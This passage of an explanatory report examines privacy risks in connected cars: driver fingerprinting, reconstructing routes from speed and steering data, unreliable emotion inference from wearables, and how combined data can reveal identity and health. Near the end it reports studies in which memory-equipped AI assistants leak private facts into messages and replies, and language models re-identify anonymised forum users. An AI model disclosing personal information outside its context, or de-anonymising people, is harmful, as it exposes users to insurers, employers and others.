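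Accuracy also falls as the group grows. *Driver2vec* (2021) reports 83.1% when choosing between two drivers, 62.5% among five and 15% among 51. The last figure is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but a method with that accuracy would be useless for picking one person out of a city. For a couple who share a car, 83% accuracy is already informative, and a company could combine results from many short stretches of driving.

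Some drivers are much easier to recognise than others. In *Automatic Driver Identification from In-Vehicle Network Logs* (2019), a study of 33 drivers, accuracy was at least 95% for the most recognisable driver and no more than 46% for the least. The most experienced drivers were the easiest to distinguish. Average accuracy can therefore obscure large differences in risk between drivers.

The signals can also come from a phone. *Mobile IMUs Reveal Driver's Identity From Vehicle Turns* (2017) reports up to 95.3% accuracy in identifying drivers from a group of 12, using phone motion-sensor data from more than one turn. A driver who refuses to share telemetry with the carmaker could still reveal similar information through a phone app.

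The broadest evidence comes from *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026), which collected everyday trips by 465 drivers in 115 car models and tested whether a system could recognise people it had not seen in training. Given one to ten minutes of a person's driving, the system had to recognise that person on a different trip. The best learned models scored 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.707 for simple statistical summaries of the driving. When the researchers compared people driving the same car model in similar traffic, the learned models still found differences between them, while the simple summaries were close to guessing.

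That result is stronger evidence of a lasting driving style than the small studies provided. It's still unclear how well a driving fingerprint can identify someone in a different car, since only 20 of the drivers appeared in more than one car model. The project also found that machine-learning models given only road video could identify people about as well, largely by recognising their routes.

Recognising a driver by her usual road is an error in research on driving style, but it makes less difference to the driver, because a company that does this has still identified her. The distinction between route and driving style matters most when two people share a car and a commute, since only their behaviour can then tell them apart. Reliably identifying drivers by their behaviour would help an assistant avoid saving a husband's preferences under his wife's name, but it would also show who had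 been driving when neither had logged in.

### Reconstructing a route from speed

Some US insurers offered discounts to drivers who plugged in a device that recorded speed but not GPS position, and presented this as protecting privacy. Firner and colleagues tested that claim by trying to work out from the speed data where the car went on each trip. They assumed the starting point was known, because an insurer already has the customer's home address.

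Speed multiplied by time gives the distance travelled, but not the direction. The number of possible routes grows quickly with distance, and the researchers counted more than 10,000 within a mile of one home. Their method, elastic pathing, uses the road map to reject most of them. If the car stops, there should be a junction near that point on the route. If a route includes a sharp turn, the car must have slowed enough to make it, because the turning radius a car needs grows with the square of its speed.

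The estimated distances never match the map exactly, because drivers change lanes and take corners differently. The software therefore stretches or shortens the estimate until a stop lines up with a junction, fixes the route at that point and continues. Each adjustment adds to the route's error score. The software always extends the route with the lowest score, so it does not have to try every possible route.

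On 240 trips, the first version of the method estimated the destination to within 250 metres for 10% of trips and within 500 metres for 20%. Gao and colleagues later improved the method. The new version was accurate to within 250 metres for 17% of 254 trips in New Jersey and 15.5% of 691 trips in Seattle. It was accurate to within 500 metres for 24% of the New Jersey trips and 27.5% of the Seattle trips.

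Most of the guesses were therefore wrong, so a single guess is poor evidence of where somebody went. But a commuter repeats the same trip many times, so the software gets more chances to find the regular destination. Even an incomplete answer can rule out places, and may show that someone who usually shops after work drove the other way. A recovered route also reveals speeding, because the company can compare the car's speed with the limit on that road.

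In *Survey of Automotive Privacy Regulations and Privacy-Related Attacks*, Pesé and Shin (2019) ranked location, speed and steering angle as the riskiest of 20 types of car data. The ranking is only a rough guide because it mostly counted the kinds of attack each signal could support.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CANTraj*, have since measured the difference on 776 drives by 94 people whose data they had not used for training. They gave the software a known position and direction of travel, a road map and five minutes of signals. They counted a route as recovered if at least 80% of it lay within 50 metres of the software's estimate. One method recovered 56% of the routes from speed alone and 87% with steering added. The median position error with steering was 43 metres. Without the map it was 921 metres, because small errors in direction accumulate until the estimated path leaves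 the road.

These figures are consistent with the lower ones from elastic pathing, which had to find the end of a whole trip, because errors grow with time. After 15 minutes, the speed-only methods were typically more than three kilometres off, while the best method that used steering had a median error of 303 metres. Speed alone also worked much worse where roads were dense, so a city driver has somewhat more protection than a rural driver.

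The comparison is also a reason to be cautious about the highest reported success rates. In *CAN-Trace Attack*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported rates of up to 90.59% in an urban area and 99.41% in a suburban one, using speed and accelerator-pedal data. They assumed that the attacker knew which city or suburb the car was in, but not where the trip began. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method and supplied the starting point, it found a match in only 2 of 245 five-minute recordings. They had to adapt it to a different task, so this does not disprove the original result, but it suggests that the high rates depend on conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

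Someone using these methods may not know when the result is wrong. With steering data, the confidence score of one of the best methods was no better than chance at separating correct routes from incorrect ones. A company could therefore unknowingly attribute a visit to a driver who never made it.

### What switching off location sharing leaves behind

How much privacy a driver gains by turning off location sharing depends on what data the car still sends. If the setting stops only GPS coordinates, and the carmaker still receives timestamped speed and steering readings, it could reconstruct much of a short trip from a known starting point, which the driver's home address may provide. With speed readings alone, it would usually get the destination of a single trip wrong, but might still learn the places she visits regularly.

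Even coarse readings can reveal a route. When Wang and colleagues reduced the steering data to one value every five seconds, one of their main methods recovered only about 3 to 6 percentage points fewer routes. Rounding the steering angle to the nearest ten degrees made almost no difference. Occasional reports of events such as hard braking reveal less about the route, because they leave long gaps in which the car could have taken many roads. How much protection the switch gives depends on which kind of record leaves the car, and carmakers' privacy statements rarely make this clear.

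None of these studies found a carmaker or insurer reconstructing customers' routes in this way. A company that already holds GPS data has no reason to. The risk is greater when a company shares or keeps data that it assumes contains no locations.

Turning the setting off also does not erase earlier trips, which a carmaker such as General Motors may keep for years. Those trips show where the driver is likely to go, so the company could compare a new speed record with a few familiar routes instead of searching every road around her home. That should be easier than the task the researchers tested.

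## What wearables and emotion inference add, and how often they are wrong

Routes and pedal movements show what a driver did. A watch or cabin camera adds information about her body, such as her heart rate or whether her eyes were closing. Sensors can measure some of these things well, but using them to infer how she felt is much harder. In some recent driver studies, inferences from body signals alone were little better than guessing.

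### What each signal measures

Emotion inference takes two steps. A sensor measures something physical, such as the time between heartbeats, and software then infers a mental state from it. The second step is usually less reliable, because many causes can produce the same reading.

| Signal | What the system measures | What it may infer | What else could cause the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Eye opening, mouth shape, head position | Drowsiness, distraction, anger, happiness | Low sun, talking, a habitual frown |
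| Voice | Pitch, loudness, rhythm | Anger, anxiety, sadness | A cold, or speaking up over road noise |
| Words | Topic and phrasing | Worry, frustration, low mood | Sarcasm, or repeating what someone else said |
| Heart rate and its variability | Beats per minute and the timing between beats | Stress, excitement, tiredness | Coffee, illness, running to the car |
| Breathing | Chest movement, or slight colour changes in the skin | Stress or calm | Conversation, a bumpy road |
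| Sleep data | Movement and pulse overnight | Time asleep, fatigue | Lying awake without moving |
| Steering and braking | Size and timing of the driver's inputs | Stress, drowsiness, distraction | Traffic, crosswind, potholes |

Stress often raises the heart rate and reduces heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between beats varies. But excitement or sexual arousal can also speed up the heart, the researcher Eiko Fried points out in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025). Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, is also ambiguous because it responds similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025).

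A car can also measure pulse and breathing without a watch. For *PhysDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people driving on real roads in Guangzhou, China, with a colour camera, a near-infrared camera and a radar unit that detects small movements of the chest. They compared the results with readings from sensors attached to the drivers, and tested each model on people who were not in its training data.

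The best radar model was off by an average of 3.7 heartbeats and 1.5 breaths a minute. The best colour-camera model was off by 6.3 heartbeats a minute, and the best near-infrared one by 10.7. Talking made the methods less accurate, which is a problem for an assistant that encourages conversation. Potholes and congestion together increased the radar error by about 13%, and the colour-camera models tested across lighting conditions did worst at night. Most of the drivers were young and of East Asian descent, so the camera results may not hold for people with other skin tones.

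An average pulse is also easier to measure than the exact timing of each beat, which a system needs to calculate heart-rate variability. When Wang and colleagues used radar to reconstruct the heart's electrical signal and calculated the pulse from it, the error rose to about 30 beats a minute or more. Their radar could estimate heart rate, but it was a poor basis for the variability measures that many stress scores use.

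### Drowsiness, distraction and the safety case

Drowsiness and distraction detection relies on signs that anyone watching the video could check, such as closed eyes or a phone in the driver's hand. A recording can't settle in the same way whether the driver was angry, sad or stressed. European Union law also treats fatigue differently from emotion.

*InCarEmo* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects fatigue from the driver's eyes and mouth. It locates points around each eye and divides the height of the eye opening by its width, a ratio that falls as the eyelids close. It then calculates how often the ratio drops below a threshold, and uses a similar measurement of the mouth to detect yawns. A separate image model detects distraction by identifying actions such as drinking or using a phone.

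These systems are easier to check, but that does not make them accurate. Yang and colleagues' system identified fatigue with 85% accuracy and distraction with 81%, about the same as its result for emotions. The fatigue set had only 230 clips and the distraction set 270, and the participants were acting in parked cars. Pretending to yawn may look quite different from struggling to stay awake on a motorway. *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification* (2026) cites earlier work that detected drowsiness with 96% accuracy from a combination of body signals and video.

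The case for safety monitoring is still strong. Road crashes kill more than 120 people a day in the United States, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). A sleepy driver may not realise how impaired she is, and she could die if the system fails to warn her. A false alarm only annoys her briefly, so it can make sense to accept many of them, provided that they don't become so irritating that she ignores the system or turns it off.

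The safety case for detecting stress is weaker but has some support. In a simulator study, Avramidis and colleagues found that people's steering and speed varied more when their model estimated higher stress from body signals. The study did not test whether a warning would improve driving. An assistant may also be able to help without guessing a driver's mood. Susak and colleagues describe earlier research in which drivers who had a conversation reported feeling less sleepy, although their mental workload increased.

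### Linking a watch to a car

The clearest documented link between a car and a wearable is a Mercedes-branded version of Garmin's vívoactive 3 watch. Mercedes-Benz and Garmin presented it at CES in 2019, and it could send heart rate and stress levels to the car, according to TechRadar's *Mercedes-Benz and Garmin smartwatch could tell your car how stressed you are*. The launch announcement, reposted by Conceptcarz, describes an algorithm that worked out the wearer's stress level and recommended a comfort programme, which the driver could accept.

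Mercedes-Benz was still selling the feature in its UK online shop in 2025. The product page, *ENERGIZING COMFORT*, describes a subscription with five programmes that adjust functions such as lighting, seat massage and air conditioning. The software recommends a programme based on traffic, weather, trip duration and other vehicle data. If the driver links a compatible watch, it can also use what the company calls the driver's "current physical and mental state".

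To set up the link, the driver connects her phone to the car as its main phone and pairs the watch with the phone through Garmin's app. She then consents to the transfer in the Mercedes-Benz app or her online profile. Mercedes-Benz says the data go directly from the watch to the vehicle by Bluetooth. It gives no retention period on the product page and does not say that its conversational assistant uses the watch data. Still, the product is sold to ordinary drivers and combines trip, vehicle and wearable data, which goes further than anything GM describes.

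The connection can also provide more than the driver's current pulse. In Wareable's *Why there's more of a buzz for bringing wearables into the car*, a Garmin representative said that carmakers could use the company's software to get live readings and several days of historical data, and that they were interested in sleep patterns. That history could cover nights and weekends the driver spent away from the car.

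### Watch scores and felt stress

Garmin's stress score runs from 0 to 100. The watch measures heart-rate variability through an optical sensor and calculates a new score every three minutes, as *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains. The software gives no score when it detects physical activity, so that exercise is not recorded as stress. Posture and the time of day may still affect the score.

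*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, by Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, is the largest comparison of wearable data with people's own reports. For three months, 781 students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin vívosmart 4, which is on Mercedes-Benz's compatibility list. A phone app asked them four times a day how they felt. The researchers then tested whether each person's watch readings changed along with their answers.

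The watch's stress scores barely tracked the stress that students reported. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread, the watch score rose by only 0.026 standard deviations. For a substantial number of students, the estimated relationship was reversed, with scores falling as reported stress rose. Differences in reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the scores, while the time of day explained far more.

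The results were better for tiredness and sleep, with equivalent figures of 0.082 and 0.26. The researchers compared tiredness with Garmin's "body battery" energy score. For sleep, each additional point on a seven-point quality scale went with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep. For an assistant like the one Agrawal proposes, a short night's sleep would be better evidence than a high stress score that a driver might be tired. Sleep records are also intimate, since they show when someone goes to bed and how often they sleep badly.

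Despite the weak result for stress, the watch may be measuring physical arousal correctly while the students are describing something else. People's reports of their own stress are also imperfect. Most of the students reported fairly low stress, and the researchers did not study them while driving. Even so, a car that acts on the score as if it measured felt stress would often be wrong about people like them.

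*Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress research in college students, describes one study in which higher Garmin stress scores were associated with moderately and strongly positive moods, but not with intense negative ones. A car using that score might start a calming programme for someone who has just had good news. Other devices may also measure stress poorly. *Can heart rate variability data from the Apple Watch electrocardiogram quantify stress?* found only weak correlations between the watch's measurements and the stress people reported.

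### Tests on drivers

Driver studies often report much higher accuracy, but they define stress or emotion in very different ways. *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving* (Valergaki, Nicodemou and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines stress as the parts of a simulated drive in which people had to send text messages. Several of the results below use AUROC, the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stressful moment than to a calm one. Guessing gives 0.5. For all the results below, the researchers tested the model on people whose data they had not used to train it.

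| Study | People and setting | What counted as the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 25 people acting in parked cars | The emotion in the script | 82% correct among six categories |
| Valergaki and colleagues | Drivers in a simulator | Whether it was a texting phase | AUROC 0.92 with face and body signals, 0.53 with body signals alone |
| Avramidis and colleagues | 31 drivers in a simulator | Whether a staged event had just occurred | AUROC 0.66 after correcting for gradual changes |
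| van Elburg and colleagues | 32 simulator passengers, 24 analysed | Passengers' own comfort ratings | Software rarely detected fear in their faces |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 drivers on real roads | Pulse and breathing from attached sensors | Average radar error of 3.7 beats a minute |

The only one of these studies on real roads did not try to recognise emotions.

Yang and colleagues trained participants to perform and gave them scripts on subjects such as traffic and trip plans. Annotators checked whether each expression matched the intended emotion, and the team re-recorded clips that did not match. This makes the dataset consistent, but it removes many cases that would be difficult in a real car, such as an angry person who keeps a straight face. The team set aside only a tenth of the dataset for testing, so the test set probably included just two or three people.

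Accuracy was 82% using voice, face and words together, compared with 74% for voice alone, 71% for the face and 42% for words. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, reached 76% using images and words without any training on the dataset. This matters for privacy because a general model that already receives the conversation and camera images could be asked to infer emotion, so a carmaker may not need specialised software. GPT-4o did much worse on fatigue, at 38%, so accuracy on one of these tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

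The 0.92 in Valergaki and colleagues' study may also be partly due to the model learning to recognise texting. Head position was among the strongest signs of "stress", along with mouth and jaw movements, and someone who is texting has to look at a phone. Recognising texting would be useful for detecting distraction, but it would not show that the driver felt stressed. The method compared each person with a recording of their own normal driving, which a carmaker using it would have to collect and keep.

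The body signals in that study were heart rate, breathing rate and sweat around the nose. Their averages changed clearly during texting, but a model using only these signals performed close to chance on individual nine-second stretches. A real average difference across a group can still be too small or irregular to classify one driver at one moment.

Avramidis and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and Toyota's research institute, showed that a stress detector can easily learn to detect something other than stress. Their participants first drove freely, then faced events such as fog, a crash and a delivery van that kept stopping in front of them, and finally had a recovery period without stressors. A model separated the stressful phase from the earlier free driving with an AUROC of 0.77.

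But body readings also drift over time. Skin under an electrode, for example, gradually becomes moister, which changes its conductance. The model had partly learned to tell early readings from late ones, and it rated the recovery period as more stressful than the events. When the researchers compared moments shortly after an event with other moments in the same phase, and adjusted for each person's readings across the session, the AUROC fell to 0.66.

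Even the corrected model detected the delivery van and the crash but did not reliably detect fog or sudden braking by another car. Its labels recorded what happened on the screen rather than what people said they felt. The measurements came from electrodes on the chest and palm, breathing belts and a temperature sensor on the nose. A watch, which collects less, would probably do no better.

These results are far below some reported accuracies. *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification* cites earlier work that classified drivers' emotions from breathing with 95% accuracy. In Avramidis and colleagues' corrected test, breathing alone was not reliably better than chance. The tasks were different, so one result does not disprove the other. But a high accuracy figure means little unless readers know what the labels were and whether the test used people who were not in the training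 data.

### The dispute over reading faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, is the best-known objection to emotion recognition. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often means something other than anger. A car could therefore miss anger in a driver who does not scowl, or mistake a driver's concentration at a difficult junction for anger.

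Van Elburg and colleagues' experiment illustrates the objection. Participants rode in a moving simulator of an automated car and turned a knob throughout to rate their comfort. In the most alarming version, the car took a corner briskly and braked for a pedestrian, and comfort ratings fell sharply. Yet 15 of the 24 people whose faces the researchers could analyse showed no detectable facial reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point, four looked surprised, and none showed fear as their main expression.

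The researchers checked the videos and found that the software had described the visible expressions correctly. People who felt uncomfortable had kept a neutral face or smiled. Better image recognition would not fix this, because the images did not show their discomfort. However, the participants were passengers who knew they were in a simulator, and real danger might produce clearer expressions.

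A car may infer emotion more accurately if it combines the driver's expression with her voice, her pulse and what is happening on the road. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding voice and words to facial expression raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. Van Elburg and colleagues also predicted comfort ratings with a separate model that did not use faces. Its predictions fell within a set margin of the ratings 56% of the time using skin conductance, 63% using the car's movements and 65% using both. However, every participant experienced the same recorded movements, so the training data was very similar to the test data.

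Combining several signals can rule out explanations that one signal leaves open, such as that a driver's pulse is high because she has just run to her car. But if a model is trained on scripted emotions, more signals can only make it better at recognising scripted emotions. Combining signals also requires more data. To tell fear from excitement, the assistant might need to know where the driver is going and why, so any gain in accuracy may reduce her privacy.

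Asking drivers about their mental state is sometimes better than inferring it, because they can refuse to answer and they know what they have disclosed. Susak and colleagues had 19 people rate the mental demand of each simulated drive on a questionnaire, then used the answers to adjust the assistant's behavior.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if the state it detects is rare. Suppose a driver is distressed on 5% of trips. The detector raises an alert on 80% of those trips (its sensitivity) and raises none on 90% of the others (its specificity).

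| Out of 1,000 trips | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not distressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, or about 30%. False alerts outnumber correct ones because there are far more ordinary trips for the detector to flag by mistake. If distress occurred on just 1% of trips, about 7% of alerts would be correct. Raising specificity to 99% in the original example would increase the share of correct alerts to 81%, so reducing false alarms helps a great deal when the state is rare.

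These figures are invented, but the problem applies to the studies above. Researchers fill their datasets with acted emotions or staged stress, while most real trips are uneventful, so a system that classifies 82% of acted clips correctly could be wrong in most of its alerts on the road.

The errors also accumulate. Someone who makes 40 trips a month, two of them distressed, would get about four false alerts and one or two correct ones. If two detectors as good as the one above made independent errors, requiring them to agree would make 77% of alerts correct, though the system would miss 36% of the distressed trips. In practice, one cause can produce errors in both. Coffee, for example, might raise a driver's pulse and make her speak faster. Someone whose normal expression looks angry could be mislabelled on almost every trip.

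### When a company keeps the wrong answer

If a car wrongly decides that a driver is stressed and changes the music, she can change it back. If it stores "stressed" under her account, the mistake can outlast the trip, and an insurer or employer who obtained the record could treat her differently because of a state she was never in. A false inference is a privacy harm because it gives other people a claim about her emotions that they may believe. The company has also collected her pulse, voice or facial images, whether or not the inference is correct.

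An inference about a driver's emotional state is hard to disprove. A driver accused of speeding can check the car's speed log, but the log can't show that she was calm. To explain a raised heart rate, she might have to disclose a pregnancy, a heart condition or a new medicine, even though she may never have agreed to have her emotions inferred.

The record may also leave out how uncertain the guess was. If software records a 60% likelihood of anger only as "angry", a correct label looks the same as a false one. If a carmaker collects only the conclusion, as General Motors may do with drowsiness, the driver may have no evidence to challenge a mistake.

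## What the combination reveals that single sources do not

A fast pulse, a remark about feeling worn out and a car parked near a clinic each have many ordinary explanations. Fewer explanations fit all three when they involve the same driver.

Combining data sources can expose a person in three ways. Details from one source can identify the person whose unnamed data appears in another. Clues that prove little separately can together support a fairly confident conclusion. Data can also leave the setting where the driver shared it, as when a reading she shared to get a better seat massage ends up with her insurer. An assistant with a long memory could do all of this while handling ordinary requests, even if nobody intended to build a profile.

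### Putting a name to a record

Knowing where someone was at a few moments is often enough to single out their movements. Conversation can also identify someone, because people mention their jobs, towns and families.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can identify people from such details. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and account handles, but left in details such as institutions and interests. A language model with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer in most of the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

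People who link a forum account to their real name probably take less care than most to stay anonymous, so the 67% is likely too high for other users. The researchers also tested their system on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It appeared to identify 9 of 33 people, though the researchers had to judge themselves whether the matches were right.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, language models found 45.1% of the pairs, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

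A carmaker might store a driver's conversations under a code instead of her name. If she has mentioned her job title, her daughter's school and the street where she grew up, someone could identify her from the transcript and then link her to the trips and pulse readings stored under the same code. Requests to a car are probably shorter and less revealing than years of forum posts, so the forum results show only that the method can work on ordinary text.

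### How weak clues add up

Suppose 2% of drivers have a certain health condition, and a company wants to estimate whether one driver has it. Her location history shows regular stops near a specialist clinic. Her watch shows a raised resting heart rate, and she often sounds breathless or mentions being tired.

The strength of a clue depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how common the clue is among people with the condition divided by how common it is among everyone else. In this invented example, half of the people with the condition make such stops and 5% of other drivers do, so the ratio is 10. The ratio is 3 for the heart rate and 4 for the speech. The table starts with 100,000 drivers and, at each step, keeps only those who fit every clue so far.

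| Clue added | Likelihood ratio | Remaining drivers with the condition | Remaining drivers without it | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Stops near the clinic | 10 | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| Raised heart rate | 3 | 600 | 980 | 38% |
| Speech | 4 | 240 | 98 | 71% |

Multiplying the odds gives the same answer. The odds start at 2 to 98, and multiplying them by 10, 3 and 4 brings them to 240 to 98, a probability of 71%. The heart rate alone would have raised the probability from 2% to only about 6%, and the speech alone to about 8%.

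This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more likely among people with the condition or among people without it. Real clues often overlap. A few bad nights could raise anyone's pulse and make them sound tired. If heart rate and speech together multiply the odds by only 5, instead of 3 × 4 = 12, the probability is about 51%.

The clinic stops can also share a cause with the other clues. A woman who drives her mother to the clinic every third week may be anxious, short of sleep and likely to talk about treatment. She would fit all three clues without having the condition, and a company that multiplied them as if they were independent would count the effects of her mother's illness three times.

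As with the distress alerts, the result is weaker when the condition is rarer. If it affects 0.5% of drivers, the same three clues give a 38% probability even when they are independent. Watches and cameras track what people feel poorly, so some real clues may have a ratio close to 1 and add almost nothing.

Whether 51% or 71% is good enough depends on the use. A doctor would not diagnose anyone on that basis, but a company choosing which drivers hear an advertisement loses little when it is wrong. In the last row, 98 of the 338 people would be on its list by mistake.

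Drivers may find this kind of risk hard to judge because they tend to consider sensors one at a time. Li, Yu and Yang (2026) interviewed 18 car users for *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*. Several worried more about cameras and microphones than about air quality, seat pressure or body signals. But one pointed out that seat-pressure and biometric data together could reveal a person's habits and routines without any camera. Another, who had just stopped sharing her car with a roommate, realised that if the air-quality sensor now picked up smoke, anyone with the data could tell that she was the smoker.

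### What language models infer from ordinary talk

In the health example, someone had to choose the clues in advance. A language model can also pick up clues that nobody thought to list, including from casual remarks.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. They gave nine models comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. The best accuracy was about 85% for the first guess and 95% within three guesses. In one example, a person made a complaint that a driver might easily make to an in-car assistant, about always getting stuck at an intersection on their commute, waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 recognised this as a manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne.

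The researchers did not know the Reddit users' real details, so they read the comments and recorded what they could work out, sometimes with the help of a search engine. The 85% therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader. The researchers estimate that the models did this work at a hundredth of the cost, which matters because few companies would pay people to read every customer's conversations. The models could still make many of the inferences after software had removed personal details from the text.

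Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, checked a model's guesses against what people reported about themselves. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion. A model then inferred each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, out of a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the information about country and gender.

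The model's errors were systematic. It often associated technical subjects with men and fluent English with Americans. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. In a car, a similar system could expose some drivers and misdescribe others, depending on how well they fit its stereotypes.

For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while conversations were better for age, education and voting preference. This suggests that a company with both sources could use each to fill gaps in the other. A car's location history might reveal religion even better than searches do, since it records where people go on Fridays or Sundays.

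*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single conversation, including clinical and financial ones. That result is not typical, but people do use assistants to talk through their problems, and a long drive alone gives them time to do it.

A car's microphone also picks up more than words. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer 12 attributes from audio, including health, habits, income and marital status. They paired a model that processes sound with a language model that generated questions for it and checked its reasoning. The pair outperformed sound models alone by 9.8% to 40.7%. However, part of the test used characters from television dramas, whose voices and surroundings probably match their roles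 more closely than real people's do.

### When data leave their setting

Other people already know much of what a car records about its driver. Her doctor knows her heart rate, her colleagues know where she works, and anyone on the street can see where she parks. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory, contextual integrity, to explain why sharing such facts can still violate someone's privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person originally shared it.

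*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that describe an information flow: the person the data concern, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information moves). A flow respects contextual integrity only if all five fit the norms. The table applies these features to an example in which a driver shares a heart-rate reading so that her car can choose a comfort programme, and her insurer later obtains it.

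| Feature | Watch to car | Carmaker to insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | The driver | The driver |
| Sender | The driver, through her watch | The carmaker |
| Recipient | The car's comfort system | The insurer |
| Type of information | Current heart rate | Heart rate, perhaps with the trip and time |
| Transmission principle | She agreed, for her comfort on this drive | The insurer may use it to set her price |

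The heart-rate reading is the same in both columns, but the recipient and the conditions have changed. The second flow breaks the norms of the first even if the reading is accurate and the insurer keeps it secure. The theory can also support more sharing. If the driver crashed and the car sent her heart rate to an ambulance crew, most people would probably approve, although she had never agreed to that use.

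The theory is harder to apply to talking cars because they are new and people have not settled on norms for them. Li and colleagues found that drivers disagreed even about the familiar case of insurers collecting driving data. One woman was happy to share hers and compared it to colleagues vouching that she was a good driver. Others disliked the idea, especially in cars they did not own. An insurer could argue that customers who accept a discount have created a new norm, at least for driving data. That argument would be much harder to extend to heart-rate data that the driver shared for another purpose.

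People may also base their norms on a mistaken idea of how well a safeguard works. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a survey of 300 ChatGPT users whose judgments depended more on protections such as anonymisation than on trust in the recipient. But removing names protects people less than it used to if a model can identify two-thirds of a group of forum users for a few dollars each.

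### Tests of assistants that remember

An assistant can share information in the wrong setting without being asked. Suppose a driver asks her car to tell her manager that she will be late. The message only needs to give her arrival time. An assistant that also remembers her appointments might add that she is on her way back from a clinic, and she may not notice if she is watching the road.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested general assistants for this kind of mistake in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 remembered facts each, and asked models to write messages on these people's behalf to recipients such as landlords, doctors and loan officers. Each model wrote every message five times, and the researchers counted a fact as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it did not belong.

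By this measure, GPT-4o leaked 14.8% of the facts, GPT-5 leaked 25.1% and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. One message to a university's financial aid office included the date a doctor had increased the person's blood-pressure medicine. GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of the information its messages needed.

These figures show how much of the information a model had revealed by the end of many tasks, not the share of its messages that contained a leak. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The 25.1% comes from repeating all the tasks five times. A driver who talks to her car every day would pass 40 requests within weeks, though many would be too simple to reveal anything.

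An assistant may also disclose something it was never told. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) spread the parts of a sensitive fact across several conversations. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and its booking code in another. A later conversation includes a directory showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The conversations reveal that the user is going to counselling only when they are combined.

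The researchers built 288 such cases, gave the model an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact, and told it not to volunteer private information that the task did not need. With six memory systems, the model revealed the whole fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, and in 22.9% when it received the full conversations. A case counted only if the model revealed the fact in at least two of three attempts. The main test used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Across other models and settings, the rates for the memory systems ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

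Yang and colleagues then replaced the names and codes that connected the records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% of the cases they compared with one memory system, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. The links between the records therefore caused many of the disclosures. A carmaker that checks each stored memory for sensitive words could miss this risk, because a date or a booking code looks harmless on its own.

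Another common mistake is to bring up an irrelevant memory in a reply. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each accompanied by memories from unrelated parts of the person's life. A model failed a question if at least one of three answers used such a memory inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for questions that would cause failures, so these rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. The wide range suggests that a carmaker's choice of model could make a large difference.

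When a car's assistant brings up an irrelevant memory, passengers can hear it through the loudspeakers, whereas on a phone usually only the owner sees it.

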